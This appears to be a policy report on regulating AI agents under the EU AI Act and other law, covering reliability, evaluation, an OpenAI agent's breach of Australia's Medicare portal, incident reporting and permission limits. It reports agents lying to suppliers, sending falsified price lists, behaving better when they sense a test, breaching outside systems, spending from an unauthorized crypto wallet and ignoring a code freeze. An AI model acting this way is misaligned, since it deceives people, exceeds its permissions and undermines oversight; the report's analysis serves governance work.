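### What a 99 percent success rate hides

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.99^100, which is about 37%. Longer tasks need far more reliable steps:

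| Success rate per step | All 100 steps succeed | All 2,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | About 1 in 500 million |
| 99.9% | 90% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 82% |

A conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026) lists a run of Vending-Bench 2 at about 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks at 175 or fewer. A model that gets 99% of turns right would almost never finish such a run without a mistake. It could still make a profit, though, because a mistake doesn't have to ruin the run. For example, a shopkeeper who orders too much cola can order less the next week.

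Mistakes also tend to cluster, contrary to the assumption of independence. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model in the original simulation had some runs that went off course, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some runs fell into loops, and the models rarely recovered from them.

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how many of their runs contain mistakes, because mistakes can cluster. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 100 runs of 100 steps each, so that 99% of steps succeed. If the mistakes are scattered at random, about 63 runs contain at least one. If they all fall in the same run, every step of that run fails and the other 99 runs are perfect. A provider that reports only "99% accurate" leaves its customers unable to tell these cases apart.

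Customers can also look for steps where the agent fails. The journalist who sent 140 messages kept trying until something worked, so the agent's success rate on ordinary requests would have been a poor guide to her chances of success.

Article 15 of the Act also suggests technical redundancy, such as backup systems, to make a system robust, and this too depends on independence. If two independent checks each miss 1% of bad decisions, only one bad decision in 10,000 gets past both. But Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots, so a second agent of this kind adds much less protection than that. A simple program that blocks any sale below cost would be a better backup, because it does not fail for the same reasons.

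### Which risks does Article 9 leave out?

Article 9 suits agents better in one respect, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's lifecycle. Problems that appear after months of use can therefore count. Unfair treatment of job applicants would count, but a shop's trading losses alone would not.

However, Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this does not adequately address harm from emergent behavior and real-world interactions that providers did not foresee.

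This limit may matter less than they suggest, because a provider can reduce the damage from behavior it did not predict. Anthropic did not need to foresee the blue blazer incident to decide that a person should approve purchases. Showing the agent what each item had cost also made losses less likely, no matter who asked for a discount.

The limit matters more when the risk comes from how a customer uses the agent. An employer that opens its shop's chat to 70 people who enjoy trying to break systems changes the risk without changing the agent's design. The provider can warn against this in its instructions, but only the employer can control who joins the chat. As with human oversight, Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act demands too little of deployers such as this employer.

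### Harmless steps, harmful result

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. They also add filters, which are programs that check a request or an answer and block it if it looks harmful. This works well when all the harm is in one message, such as a request for instructions to make an illegal weapon. It also worked in the shops, where Claudius refused to supply sensitive items and the agent in the Fortune trial refused to buy firearms.

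Filters do less well when each step looks harmless. In one simulated year in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and emailed the results to a new supplier as the prices its previous distributor had charged. Looking up old prices and multiplying them are both harmless, and the email looks like ordinary negotiation unless someone compares it with the purchase records. An agent can do this with only those records and permission to send messages, so the assumption that an assessor can judge risk output by output fails by level 3.

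The harm can also build up slowly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a hijacked agent that advises someone on money or health. Each piece of advice may seem helpful, but the agent gradually steers the person's decisions by choosing what to emphasize.

A stricter filter interrupts long tasks more often. If it wrongly blocks one harmless step in 200, it will interrupt a run of 2,000 steps about ten times. Limiting totals would often be better. For example, a program could cap the total discounts a shop gives in a week, however reasonable each one looks.

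Models may also refuse harmful requests less reliably when they use tools than when they chat. BrowserART, a benchmark that researchers from Scale AI and other institutions published in 2024, contains 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Models that refused harmful instructions as chatbots often attempted them as browser agents. Those models are long out of date, so the result is not evidence about how today's models behave, but it is a good reason to test refusals with tools attached.

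### What the Code of Practice asks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes tests of this kind. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter covers providers of models with systemic risk. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, these providers must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks their models may create.

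The provider works out how harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how severe the harm might be. The tests must show what the model can do within a larger system with tools, as well as how it answers single questions. Outside evaluators take part, and the provider keeps collecting information after release. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is too high, the provider must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

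Gardhouse and colleagues consider the duties on model providers the Act's most significant response to unreliable agents, and call the Code's requirements "comparatively comprehensive and adaptive". For example, a provider might have to let an agent manage customer requests for a long time and watch whether it starts pursuing its goal in problematic ways. They also approve of the Code's security measures, which cover theft of a model and a model copying itself outside the provider's control.

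They find the Code weaker on what to do about the problems such tests reveal:

- Blocking certain requests or adjusting the training helps with particular inputs and isolated actions, but much less with an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy.
- Releasing a powerful model in stages can keep it from some malicious users. After that, it gives the provider no control over how customers build the model into agents.
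- Outside evaluations take place at set intervals and can miss misuse that develops slowly.

Gardhouse and Oueslati add that the Code recognizes risks from interactions between agents but does not explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them. They want the Commission's AI Office to issue guidance, since these duties already apply.

This weakness arises partly because the Code's chapter is written for model providers, which may never see a shop's accounts and so would struggle to notice excessive discounts. The company that builds the shop agent could notice them, but the chapter does not address it. The chapter also covers only systemic risks, and a shop giving away its stock falls far below that threshold.

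### Can results replace accuracy?

A sensible reply to the criticism of Article 15 is that a shop's owner can judge a manager from the accounts and the complaints, without an answer key. The owner gives a new manager more responsibility over time. A provider could likewise measure an agent's results, first in simulations and then in small real trials. The research group Epoch AI has tried something similar with its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models the group tested met the standard it expects of an employee.

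GPT-6 Sol had the second-highest profit on Vending-Bench 2 in September, but Andon found that it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. A useful test would have to count false statements and unpaid bills as well as profit.

A profit score can also reward doing very little. In a test that Andon published in December 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business and no human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 12 sales across all the businesses and a loss for each one, ranging from $18 to $503. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and still came first, with an average loss of $89, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours, so the test is weak evidence about what the models could do in a year.

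A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in computing fees, which is cheap enough to repeat, but models increasingly recognize simulations. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model remembered details from a paper about the benchmark and suspected that complaints and a supplier's bankruptcy were part of the test. It also placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices.

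In other tests, the same model behaved better when there were signs that its behavior was being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behavior. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task.

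Anthropic's own tests suggest the same problem. In 43% of its automated audits of the related model Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company says little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that information, a provider cannot tell whether a simulation makes an agent look safer or less capable than it will be in use.

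Real trials avoid some of this, but their results depend on who takes part. Anthropic's employees eventually grew tired of tricking Claudius, which made the shop look more reliable. The journalists had new ideas and emptied the machine within days. A staged trial should therefore include strangers who are trying to break the agent, and set a firm limit on what it can lose. A regulator would learn much more from such a trial, combined with accuracy tests for decisions that have a correct answer, than from a single percentage.

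### The missing standards

Article 15 neither requires nor rules out such trials. It leaves the details to European technical standards, which are delayed. Nannini and colleagues identify two important drafts: prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18228 on risk management. The risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is when they identify its risks.

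In early 2026 both were still confidential working drafts that had not reached public consultation. The European standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year, and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote in the consultation. Neither of the two working drafts had appeared by October.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks. If a standard treats accuracy only as the share of correct answers, the provider of an agent that manages a café could test whether the agent reads application forms correctly and report an excellent score. The provider would have little reason to test how the agent behaves after a month of running the café.

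## The Medicare portal breach: incident reports and the research exemption

Developers test agents before release to protect customers from failures, but an agent that can reach other people's systems during a test can already do harm outside the company. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September.

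### From June to September

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then got into the Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. Most of the dates below come from that article, which uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

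| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal early in the morning and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
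| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologizes |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California when it happened.

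OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that Albanese said there were no "broader compromises" to Australia's network but called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

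OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. In the meantime, on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber security agency, published a notice warning about a different OpenAI test, in which models had accessed the AI platform Hugging Face. The agency did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal five weeks earlier.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that it should have handled its response better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company also named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce.

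OpenAI had similar delays with other incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI's disclosures page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and that OpenAI had generally discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, on 26 June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September.

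### Who had to tell Services Australia?

No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to tell the agency. The country's privacy law requires an organization that holds personal information to notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Services Australia would have had that duty, and only if the agent had reached personal information. The country's critical infrastructure law likewise requires whoever runs the affected system to report.

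Services Australia also cannot compel other organizations to share details of a breach involving credentials it has issued, according to agency plans quoted in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The federal auditor has recommended giving it this power. But the proposal concerns organizations that lose Medicare numbers, so it would not cover a company whose software broke into the agency.

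These laws make sense for ordinary hacking, where the intruder hides and only the victim is likely to report anything. But an AI company can be identified and may hold a complete record of what its agent did, so it can often describe the intrusion better than the victim can. Requiring AI companies to report intrusions by their agents would therefore be practical. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

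### Why product law starts with the sale

Product law usually assumes that harm begins once a product is on the market. A toaster that catches fire in the manufacturer's laboratory endangers the staff, whom workplace law protects, but no customer has bought it. So the manufacturer has to make the toaster safe before selling it and report serious faults afterwards. The assumption also works for most chatbots, because if one gives a dangerous answer in a test, a tester reads and records it.

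The research exemption stops working at level 1, when a developer lets an agent read outside data. The Medicare agent's task was only to gather information, but it entered someone else's system without any customer involved.

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

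The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) give an example of the first exemption, Article 2(6). Researchers who build a talking AI system to find out whether people can tell it from a human need not reveal that it is AI, unless they also use the system for something else. A company that trains models in order to sell them can hardly claim that research is its sole purpose, so this exemption is of little use to OpenAI. The dispute is mainly about Article 2(8).

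On that article, the Commission repeats that real-world testing is not exempt, whether inside or outside a regulatory sandbox (a trial scheme supervised by an authority). It doesn't discuss an agent that reaches the real world by accident.

### Is an escaped agent still in research?

The companies can argue that the wording of Article 2(8) exempts testing as an activity, so the exemption still applies when a test goes wrong. Similarly, if an explosion in a chemistry laboratory breaks a neighbor's windows, the chemist was still doing research, and the neighbor can rely on other laws.

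The Act's definition of real-world testing also helps them. Article 3(57) describes it as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to collect reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This sounds like a planned field trial. An OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, but nobody had planned to test it there.

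The opposing argument is that lawmakers presumably kept real-world tests within the Act because outsiders bear the risk, and outsiders bear the same risk when an agent gets out by mistake. It would be strange if a company had to follow the Act during a careful field trial but not after losing control of an agent.

Article 55(1)(b) gives this side firmer support. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would mean very little if Article 2(8) exempted everything that happens before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could argue that Article 55 does not apply to an unreleased prototype.

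Each model also loses the exemption when it goes on sale. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the Hugging Face test combined GPT-5.6 Sol with an internal prototype. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time, Article 2(8) could cover the prototype but not Sol, although both were working on the same task.

The Medicare agent is a harder case for the companies than the one that reached Hugging Face. It was researching real spending figures, and the exercise seems to have given it access to the live internet. It exceeded the limits of its task, but it may never have had to leave a closed environment. That makes the exercise closer to testing in real-world conditions, though it may not meet every part of the definition. OpenAI has since blocked such access during training and evaluation, according to Forlini.

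An accident during research probably does not count as a product launch. But a company that already sells advanced models in the EU should have to consider what its next model might do during training, and Article 55(1)(b) gives the Commission a reasonable basis for requiring this. A case based on poor preparation would be stronger than one that treated each intrusion as a separate offense.

### The Commission's inquiries

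The Commission seems to be preparing a case of this kind. In October its AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organizations, but do not appear to concern Medicare. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

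Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents affected any organizations based in the EU. Officially, it says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

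Timing may also be disputed. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press points out that the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until August 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. The timing would matter less if the Commission found that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate after those powers took effect.

### Three duties to report

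The AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents, one for high-risk systems and one for the most capable models. California's SB 53, the law for developers of very large models, adds a third.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system on the EU market | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority of the member state where it happened |
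| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incidents, which the Act defines by the same kinds of harm | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice sets between 2 and 15 days | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or in an emergency a suitable authority such as the police |

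Article 73 will matter in practice only from December 2027. It would not have covered the Medicare breach anyway, since the agent was neither on the EU market nor high-risk, and the portal was in Australia. Suppose a high-risk agent on sale in the EU had entered a German health insurer's statistics portal and read the same kinds of file. If, as in the Medicare breach, nobody was hurt, the portal kept running and no personal data leaked, the provider would probably still have nothing to report. If the agent had opened patient records, the breach of data protection duties could be reportable, and the provider would have 15 days to report it. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach by 12 August, so under that deadline its report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the email it sent.

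Article 55(1)(c) fits better because it applies to the company behind the model, whatever the agent's purpose. Its definition of a serious incident still depends on the resulting harm, but the Code of Practice includes serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. If the Medicare breach had happened in the EU and counted as serious, the deadline would have been 17 August. OpenAI could still have argued that Article 55 did not yet apply because the model was in research.

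SB 53 avoids that dispute because it applies from the start of training, not only after release. However, it defines an incident very narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer can count without any injury, but OpenAI's account of the breach does not suggest that the agent did this. OpenAI would therefore probably have had nothing to report in California.

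None of the three rules requires a company to tell the victim. If OpenAI had owed a report under Article 55(1)(c), it could have met the duty by writing to regulators in Brussels while the vulnerability at Services Australia stayed open. Under SB 53, companies report to a state office in California except in emergencies. A regulator might pass on a warning, but the operator of a vulnerable system needs to hear first because only the operator can fix it.

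The deadlines also begin only when a company becomes aware of an incident. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but it gives companies little reason to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old runs. A company that never did so would not learn of the breach, and its deadline would never start. OpenAI says it now monitors all its evaluation and reinforcement learning traffic for this kind of behavior. Lawmakers could require such monitoring wherever an agent in training can reach outside systems.

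A rule with a lower threshold could cover only cases where an agent enters or changes an outsider's system without permission. This limit would address an objection companies might raise, that regulators would be flooded with trivial reports because agents misbehave constantly in training. OpenAI searched billions of runs, and its page lists 19 incidents, which would be a manageable number of reports even if all of them had affected outsiders, and not all did.

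### Whose software caused it?

Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Establishing this would have been fairly easy in the Medicare case, because OpenAI controlled the model, the task and the test conditions. Most commercial agents, however, combine the work of several companies.

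Suppose a hospital uses a purchasing agent to compare the prices of surgical gloves. One company trained the model, a second built the agent, and a third supplied the tool that logs in to suppliers' websites. The hospital chose the permissions. One night the agent opens a supplier's confidential contracts with other hospitals. Several explanations are possible:

- The model kept trying after the website had refused it.
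- The agent's built-in instructions told it not to stop until it found the lowest price.
- The tool used an old administrator's login that it should have deleted.
- The hospital had allowed access to every supplier account.
- The supplier had left the contracts in the wrong folder.

All five could be true at once, and correcting any one of them might have prevented the incident. Each company also sees only part of what happened. The model company has the text that went in and out of its model, the tool company has a list of logins, and the supplier sees a visitor with a valid password.

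Rerunning the task may not settle the question, because the model may choose different steps and the supplier may have moved the files.

The words "reasonable likelihood" mean the provider can report before it has proof. But Article 73 places this duty only on the company that counts as the system's provider, so the tool company has no duty to report under it unless it is also a provider. Under Article 26(5), the hospital must immediately inform the provider of a serious incident, and then the authorities. If each company waits for the others to explain their part, the report may arrive late or describe the wrong cause.

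### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a method for investigating such cases in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They argue that existing collections of AI incidents rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive but useful evidence like an agent's written reasoning or browsing history. Their framework sorts the causes of an incident into three groups:

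- **System factors** come from how developers built and trained the agent, including its training data.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as a prompt injection on a page the agent reads.
- **Cognitive factors** are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

In the Medicare case, the missing safeguards would be a system factor and the portal's vulnerability a contextual one. A cognitive factor might be that the agent treated a request to research spending as permission to obtain data the public could not see. The cognitive factor is the hardest to confirm from outside, because the portal's records would show what the agent did but not how it interpreted the task.

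To tell these factors apart, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this material and provide it on request.

Two of OpenAI's other incidents show why investigators need more than logs of actions. In the cryptocurrency case, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission to pay and the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". An investigator who saw only the payment might have assumed that the question had never come up. In another case, a model bypassed access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI reported that the AI grader had marked some of the model's responses wrong and others right. If grading rewards such behavior in training,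 the cause may date from months before the incident, and only someone with access to the training records could find it. Written reasoning can also be misleading, so an investigator should compare it with the actions.

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems and are much less specific. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and supervise its operation. The article sets out the minimum contents of the logs only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For a recruitment agent, it doesn't specify whether the logs must contain the agent's reasoning, the full text of each request to a tool, or the model version. A provider could record that the agent "accessed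 an external service at 04:12" and argue that this is enough. European standards may set more detailed requirements.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. The hospital would not have to keep the model company's or the tool company's logs, because it does not control them. Even if all the companies kept their logs, an investigator would have to match the entries, and Article 12 does not require a shared reference number for each task.

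Six months may also be too short. The earliest incident on OpenAI's page happened in January 2026. If a company discovered such an incident in September, it could already have lawfully deleted the logs.

Keeping full logs for years would create a different problem. When an assistant searches a mailbox, its full log contains other people's emails, and data protection law would require a good reason for storing them that long. A company could keep a basic record of times, tools and model versions for several years, and delete the contents after a few months unless someone reports an incident. If nobody noticed an incident for nine months, the contents would be gone, but the basic record would still show which system the agent had entered and whom to tell.

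## Proposals to regulate actions and permissions

Limits on an agent's permissions can stop it from doing something wrong, while logs help investigators afterward. Many proposals for governing agents therefore focus on what an agent may do and who allowed it. They differ in how much new law they need. The most modest one needs none, because regulators would use guidance and technical standards to explain how existing statutes apply to agents.

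### The case for keeping the statutes

The EU has mostly chosen this course. Oliver Belitz writes in Conventus Law that the Commission considered using the Digital Omnibus to add concepts about agents to the AI Act, but decided against it.

One reason to leave agents out of the Act is that a broad definition stays applicable longer than a precise one. Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers omitted agents deliberately, to avoid rewriting the law for every new design. The European Commission points out that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently and that the boundary with other kinds of AI is still shifting. If lawmakers had defined an agent by, for example, the number of steps it takes without approval, developers could have added a meaningless approval click to stay below the threshold.

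Companies also benefit from stable rules. They have been preparing for the Act since 2024, and lawmakers have already moved its main dates once. Guidance can change faster than a statute. The Commission, for example, revised its transparency guidelines in less than eleven weeks.

Maartje Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, wrote *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Quebec research institute Mila on systems in which several agents interact. Nugteren argues that regulators can do much of what is needed through Commission guidance, technical standards and more expertise in the AI Office. For example, without any amendment to the Act, guidance could require providers to consider how an agent behaves when it receives conflicting instructions or deals with agents that have other goals.

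### What guidance cannot reach

The European Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk classification, and the technical standards are also late. Nannini and colleagues expect the first standards to leave out three things that matter for agents: delegation from one agent to another, memory that builds up across sessions, and agents finding new tools while they work.

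A more basic problem is that guidance cannot create new duties or extend the AI Act to companies it doesn't cover. Suppose an agent needs to convert a price into dollars, finds a conversion service online and starts using it. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, but here the provider doesn't know that the supplier exists. Nannini and colleagues conclude that companies operating such tools fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories.

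They also find a gap for agents that are neither high-risk nor part of a physical product, which the EU's general product safety law probably does not cover. The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, can apply to agents sold as software. But it deals with attacks and security weaknesses, so it does not require companies to make sure that an agent is harmless when it works normally.

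Harms can also arise between companies. Nugteren recalls the Flash Crash of 2010, when one sell order set off reactions among trading programs that briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no program had malfunctioned. Her other example is weaker. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, two language models that were safe on their own produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% for either model alone. As the title suggests, the study is better evidence about deliberate misuse than about agents that happen to interact.

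Nugteren therefore also wants the Commission to consider adding some agents to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. She discusses a proposal by Yousefi and colleagues to treat any highly autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its field. She would also look at whether the agent can start actions long after the original instruction and how sensitive its tools are. Her added criteria improve on the proposal, because a research agent that reads public websites alone all day is less worrying than one that can empty a bank account in two steps.

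However, the Commission probably could not adopt such a rule alone. Under Article 7 of the 2024 text, it can add uses to Annex III only within the eight areas already listed there. A threshold that applies in every field would need new legislation from the European Parliament and the Council, which supporters of guidance hoped to avoid.

### Listing what an agent can do

Nannini and colleagues propose a different starting point for complying with existing law. They argue that the provider should first list every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, and then use that list to work out which laws apply.

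They apply this to nine kinds of agent: customer service, recruitment, coding, finance, sales, research, IT operations, healthcare and personal assistance. Most of these share the same design, a language model that calls tools, but their legal duties differ greatly. An agent that summarizes meeting notes may have to follow little more than transparency and data protection rules, while one that suggests diagnoses is likely to count as a medical device.

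For each tool, the provider asks whether it processes personal data, interacts with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or works in a regulated sector. A "yes" points to a particular law, such as the GDPR for personal data.

The full method has twelve steps, numbered 0 to 11. The provider first checks that the product is an AI system, obtains documentation for the underlying model and decides whether the system is high-risk (steps 0 to 2). Steps 3 to 7 cover quality management, risk management, data, oversight with logging, and cybersecurity. The provider then considers the Cyber Resilience Act (step 8) and other laws (step 9). The last two steps are the conformity assessment and monitoring after sale.

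Even step 0 can be difficult for agents. If one agent delegates work to three others, the product may count as one AI system or four, depending partly on whether the provider also sells those three separately.

The order of the steps is a little odd. Nannini and colleagues call the inventory the foundation of compliance, but the detailed version appears only in step 9. A provider can hardly decide in step 2 whether an agent is high-risk without knowing what the agent can do. It would make more sense to draw up the inventory first and update it whenever someone adds a tool.

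### An inventory for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop in the EU uses an agent to handle complaints about broken goods. The customer describes the problem in a chat, and the agent can take five actions. The amounts and approval rules below are examples of what a shop might choose.

| Action | Third party | Can the shop undo it? | Spending limit | Approval | Law triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
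| Look up the order | The recipient, if it was a gift | Nothing changes, but leaked data stays leaked | No money involved; only this customer's orders | None | GDPR |
| Refund the purchase | The cardholder, if someone else paid | Only by asking for the money back | €100 per order, €2,000 a day in total | An employee, above either limit | Consumer law and payment services law |
| Cancel an unshipped order | The person expecting the parcel | Yes, until the item sells out | Orders up to €300 | The customer confirms | Contract and consumer law |
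| Email a courier to collect the item | The courier's staff | It can cancel the collection but not unsend the email | €15, once per order | None | GDPR, and Article 50(1) of the AI Act if a person may read the email |
| Block an account for suspected fraud | Family members who share the account | It can lift the block, but a sale may have ended | No money involved | Always an employee | GDPR, possibly including Article 22 on automated decisions |

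Blocking an account has the strictest approval rule even though it costs the shop nothing. It is the action most likely to treat someone unfairly, and spending limits alone would not cover it. The daily limit on the total prevents a fraudster who discovers that the agent accepts any claim about a broken lamp from collecting €99 several hundred times.

The inventory also has to change with the agent. Based on the current list, the agent is probably not high-risk. If the shop later lets it decide who may pay in installments, the agent may be assessing creditworthiness, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. In that case, the new permission would trigger the Act's strictest duties for AI systems.

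A list of actions can still leave out harm caused by doing nothing. An agent that rejects a valid complaint sends no money and changes no order, but the customer loses a refund the law guarantees. The shop should list "close a complaint without a refund" as a sixth action, with a simple way for the customer to reach a person.

### Limits outside the model

An inventory doesn't protect anyone if the agent can ignore it, as Replit's agent ignored the code freeze. Nannini and colleagues therefore insist that something outside the language model enforce the limits. In the shop, the payment service could reject any refund above €100.

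An agent should receive a password or access key only for the action it is about to take, and should never have more rights than the person it acts for. If a refund tool can pay only the original card, the agent can't send the money to a made-up account number. Claudius, the AI agent that ran Anthropic's shop, invented an account number.

Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't require predicting every sequence of steps it might take. If no tool can pay more than €100, no sequence can include a single payment of €101. Opponents can object that nobody can anticipate what an agent will do with its tools, but that is a better argument against relying on tests than against limiting permissions. With 5 tools and 6 steps there are already 5^6, or 15,625, possible sequences, and a general assistant may have dozens of tools. Nannini and colleagues use the same calculation to argue that exhaustive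 testing before release is impossible.

Combinations of permissions remain a problem, because an agent that can read orders and send emails can also leak addresses. The Spanish regulator AEPD's rule of thumb is that an agent without human oversight should do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, access sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. Nannini and colleagues trace this rule to the developer Simon Willison and to Meta.

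The refund agent might do all three, since customers can write anything in the chat. The shop could remove one by having an ordinary program read the customer's records and send the agent only "eligible, up to €80".

### Identifiers and shared records

Limits like these work inside one company. When agents from different companies deal with each other, each company sees only its own side. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues examined identifiers for agents, monitoring while they work, and logs of their activity. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), another group led by Chan argued that agents also need shared technical systems outside any single agent, much as online shopping relies on shared protocols for secure connections. Such systems could certify an agent's properties, carry incident reports or help reverse harmful actions.

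Suppose the shop's agent pays 300 refunds for broken lamps in one weekend, and many of the claims came from customers' own AI assistants. The proposed records might help as follows:

| Record | What it contains | Who could hold it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A verifiable label for one particular agent, linked to whoever is responsible for it | The issuer keeps the register, and the shop sees the label | Whether 300 customers sent the claims or one person with 300 accounts |
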